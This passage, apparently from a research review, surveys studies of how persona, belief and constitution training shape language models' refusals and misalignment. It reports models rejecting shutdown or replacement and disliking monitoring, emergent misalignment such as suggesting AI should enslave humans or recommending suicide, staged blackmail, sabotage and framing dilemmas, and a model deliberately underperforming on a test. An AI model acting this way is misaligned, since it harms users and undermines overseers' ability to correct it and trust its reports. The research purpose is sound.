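Wu and colleagues also trained models on the same sentences in three other settings. They attributed the thoughts to someone called Sam, entered them in a thought record kept by the model itself, or used them as sample answers on a therapy worksheet. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 for Sam's thoughts, 13.8 for the thought record and 11.2 for the worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. The thought record was in the first person yet had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so the use of the first person doesn't explain the difference. Persona selection predicts that a model's own replies will have more effect, because they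 are the most direct evidence about who is speaking.

Models trained on their own reactions changed their judgements about Sam, and about someone named Jordan who never appeared in training, nearly as much as their judgements about themselves. This fits the idea of a self-belief less well. The models seem to have learned an outlook on people in general as well as a view of themselves.

### Answering "I don't know"

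The result closest to a refusal comes from 817 multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers added "I don't know" as a way to abstain and measured the probability each model gave it. To hold knowledge constant, they compared the incapable and capable versions of each model on questions that both answered correctly without the extra option.

| Model and training run | "I don't know", incapable version | "I don't know", capable version | Ratio |
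|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The models had no obvious way to learn the phrase "I don't know" from the training data. It occurred in 4 of the 343 incapable reactions and 5 of the 343 worthless ones, and the worthless models abstained less. The incapable versions still put most of their probability on the other options. The ratio also compares the incapable version with the capable one, which was trained too, so part of the gap may come from the capable version becoming less hesitant. In Gemma, the other two negative beliefs also raised abstention, by 6 to 7 points across all the questions, compared with 12 for incapable. This suggests that general negativity played a larger part there.

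Before running each task, Wu and colleagues named the belief pair they expected to matter most. They also correctly predicted that worthless models would be less likely than worthy models to state a need of their own. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 points in four sets of adapters and 6.9 points in the fifth. Incapable models were more likely to stop trying after the researchers told them an answer was wrong, but in Llama and Gemma the worthless models were nearly as likely to stop.

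None of this changed how the models handled harmful requests. On 313 such requests, refusal rates stayed between 94% and 100% for the untrained models, the belief adapters, the neutral adapters and the models given a persona by prompt. This is good evidence that the training did not erode existing safety behaviour, but weak evidence about whether a self-belief can add refusals, because the untrained models already refused nearly everything. Requests that the untrained models usually accept would be a better test of that. The researchers also ran this test with a standard assistant prompt, and outside the counselling setting the beliefs kept only 44% to 88% of their original shift.

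### Prompts and a single internal direction

Putting the belief in a prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where training raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 15.8 points and the prompts raised it by about 2 at most. Fine-tuning is therefore often unnecessary to produce the behaviour, although some prompts explicitly described the relevant habits, unlike the training reactions.

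Other researchers have had less success with prompts. In *The Personality Illusion*, assigned personas showed up reliably in models' descriptions of themselves but hardly at all in their behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that persona prompts made self-descriptions steadier across conversations but didn't make behaviour match them. They also found that when a model answered a questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, its stated intentions about that task correlated with its behaviour at 0.40 on average over three tasks. Broad personality traits barely correlated with behaviour. Wu and colleagues likewise matched particular beliefs to particular tasks, which may be why their prompts had more effect.

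Wu and colleagues also looked for the belief inside the models. An activation direction is a direction in a model's internal state that tracks a trait, and researchers can add it to change behaviour. They took the average difference in internal activity between a trained and an untrained model on the 12 items at the trained level, automatic thoughts. They then added that difference to the untrained model at a single layer, without changing its weights. The largest shifts at the untrained levels were 13.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 5.8 in Qwen3-8B and 7.5 in Gemma-4-E4B, or 30% to 60% of what training produced. Adding one direction, measured only on automatic thoughts, therefore produced part of the belief at the other levels.

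### Where Beck's model failed

Beck's model distinguishes deep beliefs from surface reactions, but the language models showed no such order. Shifts were similar in size at every level, and when the researchers varied which level they trained, the changes did not spread in any particular direction. The belief that one is incapable also did not appear more strongly in situations about achievement, where it should matter most.

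In a further check, the researchers scored each reply again after the message "Say something." and subtracted that score from the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and the identity share to 35.9%, close to chance. Most of the shift therefore came from the model assigning higher probability to, for example, incapable-sounding sentences regardless of the question. That looks more like a habit of speech than a belief that shapes responses to events.

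The "I don't know" result could have the same weakness, since it is also based on the probability of a fixed phrase. The competence beliefs had a stronger effect, which suggests that the models don't simply prefer gloomy phrases, but scoring "I don't know" after a neutral message would be a useful check. It would also be useful to let the models answer the questions in their own words and read what they write.

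Some behavioural predictions were also wrong. The unlovable and lovable models showed no clear distinctive behaviour, and training didn't change how much models conformed to a user's wrong answer. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions in a negotiation more often than those with negative beliefs, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

There is some evidence that training a model on behaviour can also change how it describes itself. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on the choices a depressed person might make. On a standard depression inventory that was not in the training data, these models gave more probability to depressive answers than models trained on healthy choices did.

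### Claims of consciousness and the meaning of "I"

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans trained models on text claiming that they were conscious, then asked them about other matters. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the trained models said they disliked having their reasoning monitored, were sad about shutdown, wanted lasting memory and autonomy, and deserved moral consideration. The training text stated none of these preferences. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the models stayed cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. The 31.5% average in Graham and colleagues' consciousness test gives a rough idea of the size of such effects.

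In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), steering models' internal activity so that they asserted consciousness also moved their answers on a general social survey towards the human average.

Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for human-like answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?" and compared them with models rewarded for the opposite. Scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed by less than 0.3 points in four of the five models. The smallest model lost 1.5 points. The training thus seems to have had little effect on whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions, although the test score measures this only indirectly.

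*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about self-descriptions and refusal-like choices. Hao and Ho trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, with a separate version for each of five answers. The dialogues described what the model is and what would end it. A second model checked that none expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, such as that ending would be bad. The researchers then asked each version to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal that made no difference to performance or cost.

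| What "I" refers to | Proposal | Change in rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Replace them and delete every copy | +45 points |
| The running process | End it and start another | +52 points |
| The model family | Retire the series and delete its other members | +27 points |
| The objective | Replace it | +8 points |
| The preferences | Replace them | +24 points |

When a proposal concerned something other than what the models were trained to identify with, the rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 cases, so they didn't become more resistant to change in general. The models that identified with their weights approved 74% of proposals to shut them down when an identical copy would take over, but only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model.

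One would expect this if the models acted on the practical consequences of what they had learned. A model imitating the stock science-fiction computer that fears being switched off would presumably have objected to both shutdowns. The training data contained no refusals, which is some evidence that a model's beliefs can affect what it rejects without examples of refusing. But these models already had assistant training, and the scenario offered rejection as one of the options. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and a forced choice in an imagined situation doesn't show what a model would do with real control over its deployment.

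### Declining from doubt and from principle

Someone may decline a request because they doubt they can help, though they would if they could, or because they think they shouldn't help even though they can. Von Hagen and co-authors make the same distinction between "cannot" and "should not". Wu and colleagues' incapable models abstained as a doubtful person would, while refusing a request because it breaks a religious rule is a matter of principle. Hao and Ho's models are harder to classify because they rejected proposals out of self-preservation rather than doubt about their abilities or moral objections.

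Easier questions or extra information should reduce refusals that come from doubt but have little effect on refusals that come from principle. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention depends separately on a model's internal confidence and on its explicit assessment of its own answer. A self-belief might affect that assessment without changing the model's knowledge. Lower confidence can't fully explain Wu and colleagues' result, though. In the first Llama run, the worthless and incapable models both gave confidence ratings more than two points lower than their positive counterparts on a nine-point scale, but the increase in "I don't know" was 2.7 points for worthless and 6.8 for incapable.

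Refusals over missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 closely matched sets of prompts. The two kinds of refusal shared a large common direction, and the signals that distinguished them became sharp mainly in the last layers. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

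*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) added a third kind of refusal, declining because a question is unclear. Itai and colleagues found a direction for each kind, and adding or subtracting one direction also affected the other kinds of refusal. This supports the mechanical version of the permission explanation, in which practice at one kind of refusal makes every kind more likely. The non-moral refusals in the Catholic training data were largely about unclear questions and missing information, the two kinds that Itai and colleagues studied alongside refusals over values.

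The Catholic model refused far more contrary questions when its training data included non-moral refusals, so a classifier's accuracy may be a poor guide to what training does. Son and colleagues' lopsided result may therefore be weak evidence that training on beliefs about the self would do little for refusals on principle. A more direct test would train a base model on Catholic answers and Wu and colleagues' incapable reactions, but no refusals of any kind. If self-doubt alone makes a model more likely to refuse on principle, this model should refuse more than 17% of contrary questions, the rate for the Catholic model trained without refusals.

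## Refusals of harmful requests after narrow training

Most assistants refuse to help with a weapon or a harassment campaign, whatever their persona. Training on a single topic can change this behaviour, not just a model's opinions. It can make the model harmful on subjects the training data never mentioned, or make it refuse kinds of requests it was never trained to refuse. However, most of the experiments that found these effects used training data that already contained harmful behaviour or refusals.

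### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the paper, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to coding about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

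The experiment had two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the prompts requested for harmless educational purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither showed the effect. The educational control is a large part of the case for persona selection.

That control has not worked in every experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.3% after training on insecure code, 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, and zero without fine-tuning. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the educational data may not have been worse, but there is no sign that its harmless purpose reduced misalignment. The insecure-code rates were also far below the 20% reported by Betley and colleagues, which makes the two experiments hard to compare.

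Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice about many subjects and by rewarding them for cheating on tasks. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect information or vulnerable code. The model became misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version of the model without refusal training. Earlier refusal training may therefore give some protection, although it made little difference when OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on incorrect answers.

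Misalignment from narrow training is often easy to reverse or avoid. OpenAI reduced its insecure-code model's misalignment to 0% with 120 examples of secure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that a model can learn most of its task before it becomes misaligned. Even in the harder cases, stopping training after 75–87% of the task progress left the model aligned. The effect of persona training on refusals might depend on the length of training in the same way, so models are worth testing at several points along the way.

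### Harmful answers and lost refusals

A model has lost a refusal if it now helps with a harmful request that it used to decline. In emergent misalignment, the model instead volunteers something harmful when the user asks an ordinary question. *An Emergent Mirage* tested its misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and found no strong change in their responses. A misaligned model might therefore suggest bank robbery to a user who is short of money but still refuse to explain how to rob a bank.

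Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that measures the two changes separately. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of behaviour and exclude the subject of the training data. For four of the behaviours, such as giving dangerous instructions, a refusal counts as a good answer. For the other four, such as stating falsehoods, the benchmark leaves refusals out of the calculation because they contain nothing for the judge to check.

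Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 20 wrong. After training, it refuses 50 of them and gets 10 of the other 50 wrong. Its error rate on the questions it answers is still 20%, so that rate doesn't reflect the new refusals.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Some of the resulting models had nearly the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' questions but differed widely on the eight behaviours measured. A model's misalignment rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how its refusals changed.

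Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Probes could still identify harmful requests from all 138 models, so simple forgetting doesn't explain the change. The signal weakened at the last token before the answer begins, where the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the others.

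The study also repeated each training run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The rate of harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Many of the persona experiments, including Graham and colleagues' work on economics, trained only one model per dataset, so small differences in refusal rates between those models could easily be due to chance.

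The vegetarian model could therefore start refusing to plan pig roasts while becoming more willing to help with weapons. An experimenter who measured only one of these changes would get a misleading picture of what the persona did.

### Refusals that spread to new topics

Del Pinal and colleagues looked for emergent alignment, their term for the opposite of emergent misalignment. They began with a version of Mistral 7B trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the 240 harmful requests they used from HarmBench. They then trained copies of it on refusals of one kind of request and tested the copies on other kinds.

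The training answers followed four constitutions, which are lists of written principles:

- The Consequentialist constitution judges actions by their results.
- The Deontological one forbids some acts whatever the results.
- The Virtuous one asks for good judgement and excellence of character.
- The Subordinate one, based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", tells the AI to serve goals set by humans and not to choose its own.

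Each training example began with the helpful-only model's answer to a harmful request. A much larger model criticised the answer using one constitution and rewrote it over several rounds. The training example paired the original request with the final rewrite. When the request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all four final answers were refusals, but they gave different reasons. For instance, the Consequentialist answer cited damage to the whole team, while the Deontological one cited the co-worker's dignity and rights.

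Each model was trained on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the broad models and a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, for the narrow models. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer.

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
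| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the weakest narrow model, the Subordinate one trained on harassment, gave harmful answers 56 points less often than the original.

Some HarmBench requests resemble the narrow training data, so Del Pinal and colleagues also held out one category for each narrow model. Two model judges checked 700 harassment requests for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the researchers removed. The judges also checked the illegal requests for misinformation and found none.

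The refusals still spread to the held-out categories. On chemical and biological requests, the original model gave harmful answers 97.6% of the time, but the models trained only on harassment did so 32% to 44% of the time. On misinformation, the rate fell from 90.7% to between 13% and 29% for the models trained only on illegal acts. The transfer was incomplete, since the broad models gave harmful answers to at most 14% of the chemical and biological requests.

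Unlike the religious experiments, this one used training data that already contained moral refusals, so the models had to extend refusing from one topic to another. The Catholic model had seen moral beliefs and non-moral refusals only in separate examples, and had to combine them to refuse on moral grounds. Emergent alignment therefore shows that refusals generalize well to new topics once a model has learned some, but not that beliefs alone can produce them.

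The result also doesn't show that the constitution determined what the models refused. HarmBench requests are objectionable on almost any moral view, so a general increase in refusals would lower the harm rate just as well. It would help to test the models on harmless requests and to compare them with a model trained on the same number of plain refusals without a moral theory. The paper reports neither, although the helpful half of the training data probably made the models less likely to refuse everything.

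Testing whether worldview controls what these models refuse would require requests on which their constitutions disagree. For example, a user might ask for help breaking a promise to a friend in order to do more good for five strangers. If worldview controls refusals, the Deontological model should refuse more often than the Consequentialist one.

### What the four constitutions did to stated beliefs

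Del Pinal and colleagues checked whether the models had learned different moral views. They used 360 statements from the Model-Written Evaluations, 100 each on deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics and 60 on deferring to authority. They asked the models whether they would say each statement, and a judge marked the reply as agreement, disagreement or ambiguous. About half the statements opposed the view in question, so a model couldn't score well by always saying yes. The table shows how often selected models' answers supported each view.

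| Model | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only original | 63% | 61% | 93% | 57% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96% | 35% | 89% | 53% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32% | 84% | 76% | 38% |
| Virtuous, harassment only | 65% | 47% | 95% | 47% |
| Subordinate, harassment only | 79% | 60% | 89% | 68% |
| Subordinate, broad | 30% | 25% | 42% | 33% |

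The Deontological and Consequentialist models moved clearly towards their own theories and away from each other's. A generic "good assistant" character wouldn't produce that pattern. The Virtuous result is less informative, because the original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue ethics items.

However, the models may have learned the moral theory from the refusals themselves, because some refusals included the theory as a reason. The Deontological answer about the co-worker, for example, ends with the statement that right action depends on moral norms and not on good outcomes, which is very close to the questions in the questionnaire. The Catholic model learned doctrine from its training answers in much the same way.

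The Subordinate models are harder to interpret. After broad training, agreement with deference fell from 57% to 33%, though the constitution should have raised it, mainly because the model hedged more. It explicitly disagreed with deference on only 5% of the items, compared with 40% for the original model, but it hardly disagreed with anything else either.

Hedging can also distort the paper's summary measure, which it calls "constitutional voice":

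voice = change in agreement with the model's own view − average change on the other three views

For the broad Consequentialist model, agreement with utilitarianism rose by 21 points, while the other three scores changed by −50, −21 and −13.3, an average of −28.1. Its voice is therefore 21 + 28.1, or about +49. For the broad Subordinate model, the change on deference was −23.3 and the average of the others was −40, which gives a voice of +16.7. This looks like a moderate success only because the model moved away from deference less than it moved away from the others on average.

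The Subordinate constitution had the highest harm rate in every column of the first table, which fits Del Pinal and colleagues' prediction that training generalises worse when few characters in the pretraining text share the outlook being trained. A simpler explanation is that a constitution that praises obedience gives a model weaker grounds for refusing a user, however common such characters are. The researchers didn't measure how common they are, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

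The order of the other three constitutions depended on the training data. With broad training, the Virtuous model was the safest, and the Deontological and Consequentialist models were statistically tied. When the safety examples covered only harassment, the Consequentialist model was the safest of the three. On misinformation, the three models performed about equally well after broad training, but after training on illegal acts alone, the Consequentialist model gave harmful answers 24% of the time, compared with 15% for the Deontological model and 13% for the Virtuous one. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should test how well an ethical outlook works in new situations as well as familiar ones.

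That advice is sensible, but the exact rankings are uncertain. The significance tests treat five answers to the same request as independent results. After harassment training, the Consequentialist model's lead over the Virtuous one (18.5% against 22.0%) would be barely significant with 1,200 independent answers, and not significant with 240, one per request. The paper also reports only one training run per model. Still, the drop from 92.1% is far too large for these problems to matter.

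### Models trained never to refuse

Some developers train helpful-only models, which are meant to comply with every request. They use them to measure dangerous capabilities, since an ordinary assistant would refuse many of the tests. These models are a useful comparison for persona training because their developers tried to remove refusals, but not necessarily to change the model's character.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 post from researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, examined five such models. They were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two open models based on Qwen. The results varied widely:

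- **Leftover refusals.** The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Jinx, one of the Qwen models, still refused some questions on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.
- **Misalignment.** Jinx was often severely misaligned and wished for world domination. Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much more rarely, usually as a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.
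- **Incoherence.** Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when a user questioned them about a harmful answer they had just given.

The most relevant finding for persona training is the regret: these models would condemn an answer as inappropriate after giving it, so their stated values had outlasted their refusals. A commenter on the post took this as a sign that refusing is a shallow habit, while a sense of ethics might lie deeper. If so, teaching a model that eating animals is wrong might change what it says about a pig roast long before it changes whether it helps with one.

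OpenAI found a similar problem in its own helpful-only GPT-4o. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the model sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this more common.

The researchers then trained helpful-only models themselves and saw many of the same faults. Models trained on the same amount of harmless data did not become severely misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The researchers also trained several base models only on harmless maths conversations. These models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, and some often refused harmful requests, although their fine-tuning had included no refusals. This makes the missing comparison in the Catholic experiment more important, since some refusals may come from the base model once it starts to act as an assistant.

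Giving the models a coherent character reduced most of the problems. The researchers wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant and trained models on conversations about it, sometimes adding synthetic documents. These models were less misaligned, expressed less regret, and were better at refusing when a system prompt told them to. However, they still tended to agree with users' delusions, and those also trained on the documents sometimes deliberately underperformed on a test that gave them a reason to.

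Persona selection is a plausible explanation for the improvement. On this account, training a model only on harmful requests and willing answers favours a persona that would give such answers, and a malicious one fits. A constitution provides a more innocent reason for the answers, as the educational prompts were meant to do for insecure code. But the constitution also described some of the wanted behaviours directly, so not all of the improvement was generalisation.

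In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that character training slowed the loss of refusals when later training rewarded the opposite behaviour, but did not prevent it. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes training a safety-minded role into a model's weights to defend against attacks, partly because positive personas in a prompt had given only limited protection.

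### Asserting what the model represents as false

Persona data can also conflict with what a model has already learned about the world. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict using false but otherwise harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the most extreme.

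The less plausible the training answers were to the original model, the more misaligned it became after training on them. For models trained on wrong maths answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the most extreme. The trained models gave wrong answers in free-form writing, but still put more probability on the true answer in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

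Persona selection predicts the same pattern for a different reason. More absurd answers are stronger evidence of a dishonest character. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid may be mistaken, but someone who says it floats in the sea is probably lying or joking. In line with this, the models' internal activity moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (cunning self-interest) as the answers became more wrong.

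A second experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and trained models to state a false outcome for one event at a time. They generated the training answers in two ways. In the "instructed" version, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the "immersive" version, they described to it a world where the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

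They then used a truthfulness probe, a classifier that reads from the model's internal state how true it takes a statement to be:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

A high value for surviving belief means that the model still represents the true outcome as true, regardless of what it outputs. In the instructed version, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions, excluding one fact, about Pluto, that caused more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. On another set of questions, the correlation was 0.77. The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts. Content filters found almost nothing wrong with either version. The two versions also differed in wording, so belief may not explain the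 whole gap, but the correlation within the instructed version is hard to explain by wording alone.

This result matters for persona training because a persona's answers often state things the model may represent as false. Some of the Catholic answers presented Church teaching as fact, and the Gramenist answers described a god the experimenter had invented. If the result carries over to personas, training on such answers could make a model less honest or more harmful in general, apart from any effect on contrary questions.

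How the answers present the doctrine would then matter. An answer that only reports what Catholics believe asserts nothing false. The Gramenist data resembles the immersive version because it gave the religion a history and reasons for its rules. Teaching a religion as a list of bare assertions would carry more risk.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only factual claims, so their result may not extend to moral beliefs. A model can represent "the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid" as false, but it may not represent "killing animals for food is wrong" as either true or false. One could train two Gramenist models, one on bare assertions and one on a full account of the religion, and use a probe to measure how far each accepts the doctrine. Giving both models Betley and colleagues' questions, along with requests that conflict with the doctrine, would show whether disbelief makes them misaligned,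 less likely to refuse on religious grounds, or both.

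## Training on reasons and documents instead of examples

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers trained a model on answers and then looked for behaviour the answers hadn't shown. AI developers also need good behaviour to carry over from training to situations they can't foresee. In 2026 several groups reported on two additions to example answers. One is to explain why an action is right. The other is synthetic document training, which uses generated articles, memos or stories about a subject instead of conversations.

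### Harm that nobody asked for

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safety training after the Claude 4 models did badly in staged dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model works as an email agent and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In two others, it has the chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

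A model can pass these tests without refusing any request, because no user asks it to blackmail anyone and it only has to avoid doing so on its own. Passing therefore doesn't show that it would refuse a contrary question. The results are still relevant to whether principles taught in training affect what a model does as well as what it says.

Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. In an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Persona selection predicts this difference, since safety training would mainly have shaped the character called Claude.

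### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic first trained Sonnet 4 on dilemmas that were near-copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which a model judge found that the assistant had not taken the harmful option. This training lowered Sonnet 4's average rate of harmful action across the three test dilemmas only from 22% to 15%.

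The researchers then generated new responses with an extra system prompt, which they removed before training. The most effective version instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still passed up the harmful option, but it now discussed its ethical obligations, whereas before it had often ignored the option. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

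The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. In its conversations, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but it faces no dilemma itself and has nothing to gain.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Rate of harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, harmful option not taken | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
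| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice data thus worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on near-copies. The broader assessment matters because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without improving elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

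Claude produced the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character and values, into sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and improve that message.
5. Write an answer, with a system prompt that encourages following the constitution.
6. Reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

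The researchers then ran an ablation, leaving out one step at a time to see how much it contributed. Without the fourth step, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the sixth, it was 19%, close to the rate for the model that had received no advice data at all. The type of question therefore contributed little by itself, and nearly all the benefit depended on the final version of the answers.

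Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The ablation supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because the rewriting could change an answer's recommendations and tone as well as its reasons. An experiment could isolate the effect of the reasons by keeping each answer's recommendation and length the same and replacing its ethical reasons with practical ones.

The advice data also contain something close to refusals. In a published example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a figure, saying that the choice belongs to the people who run the grid, and then helps with the analysis. The Catholic experiment tried to keep this kind of principled deflection out of its training data. If other answers are similar, the model was learning to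 hold back for ethical reasons as well as to discuss ethics.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model expects of AIs before it learns to be an assistant. They trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. A large, well-constructed set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with much less safety training.

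Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. They narrated the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, including how it set boundaries or handled self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

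The team compared documents with conversations by converting each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. Their advantage was small on open-ended questions about values.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from pretraining documents, while chat data mainly teaches it how to use them. If the assistant in the chat data states facts the model hasn't learned, the model may learn those facts, or it may learn that the assistant makes things up. The same could happen in persona training, where a model trained on an assistant's descriptions of the Eternal Blade of Gramenism might learn about a religion, or might learn to invent one when asked.

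The evidence is mixed on whether documents or examples work better for changing a model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared the two on concern for animals, the topic closest to the vegetarian example. Their document-trained model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for one trained on instruction examples, and the effect survived later fine-tuning better. However, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, found that chat fine-tuning gave Gemini 3 Flash positive traits that held up well in unfamiliar situations. Neither result shows whether a model trained in either way would refuse to plan a pig roast.

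Documents can also teach a model what a character is like without making it fully adopt that character. After the constitution training, the models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5. A model trained on articles about vegetarians might likewise know that vegetarians refuse to cook meat without treating this as a fact about itself.

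Anthropic tested its own models with its own training data and mostly its own tests, so outsiders can't repeat most of this work. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may depend on undocumented details of Anthropic's training.

### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

Research on open models has shown more directly how documents can change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. In this stage, the model trains on documents about its model spec, a description of how it should behave and why. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme, but the models they used were Llama and Qwen.

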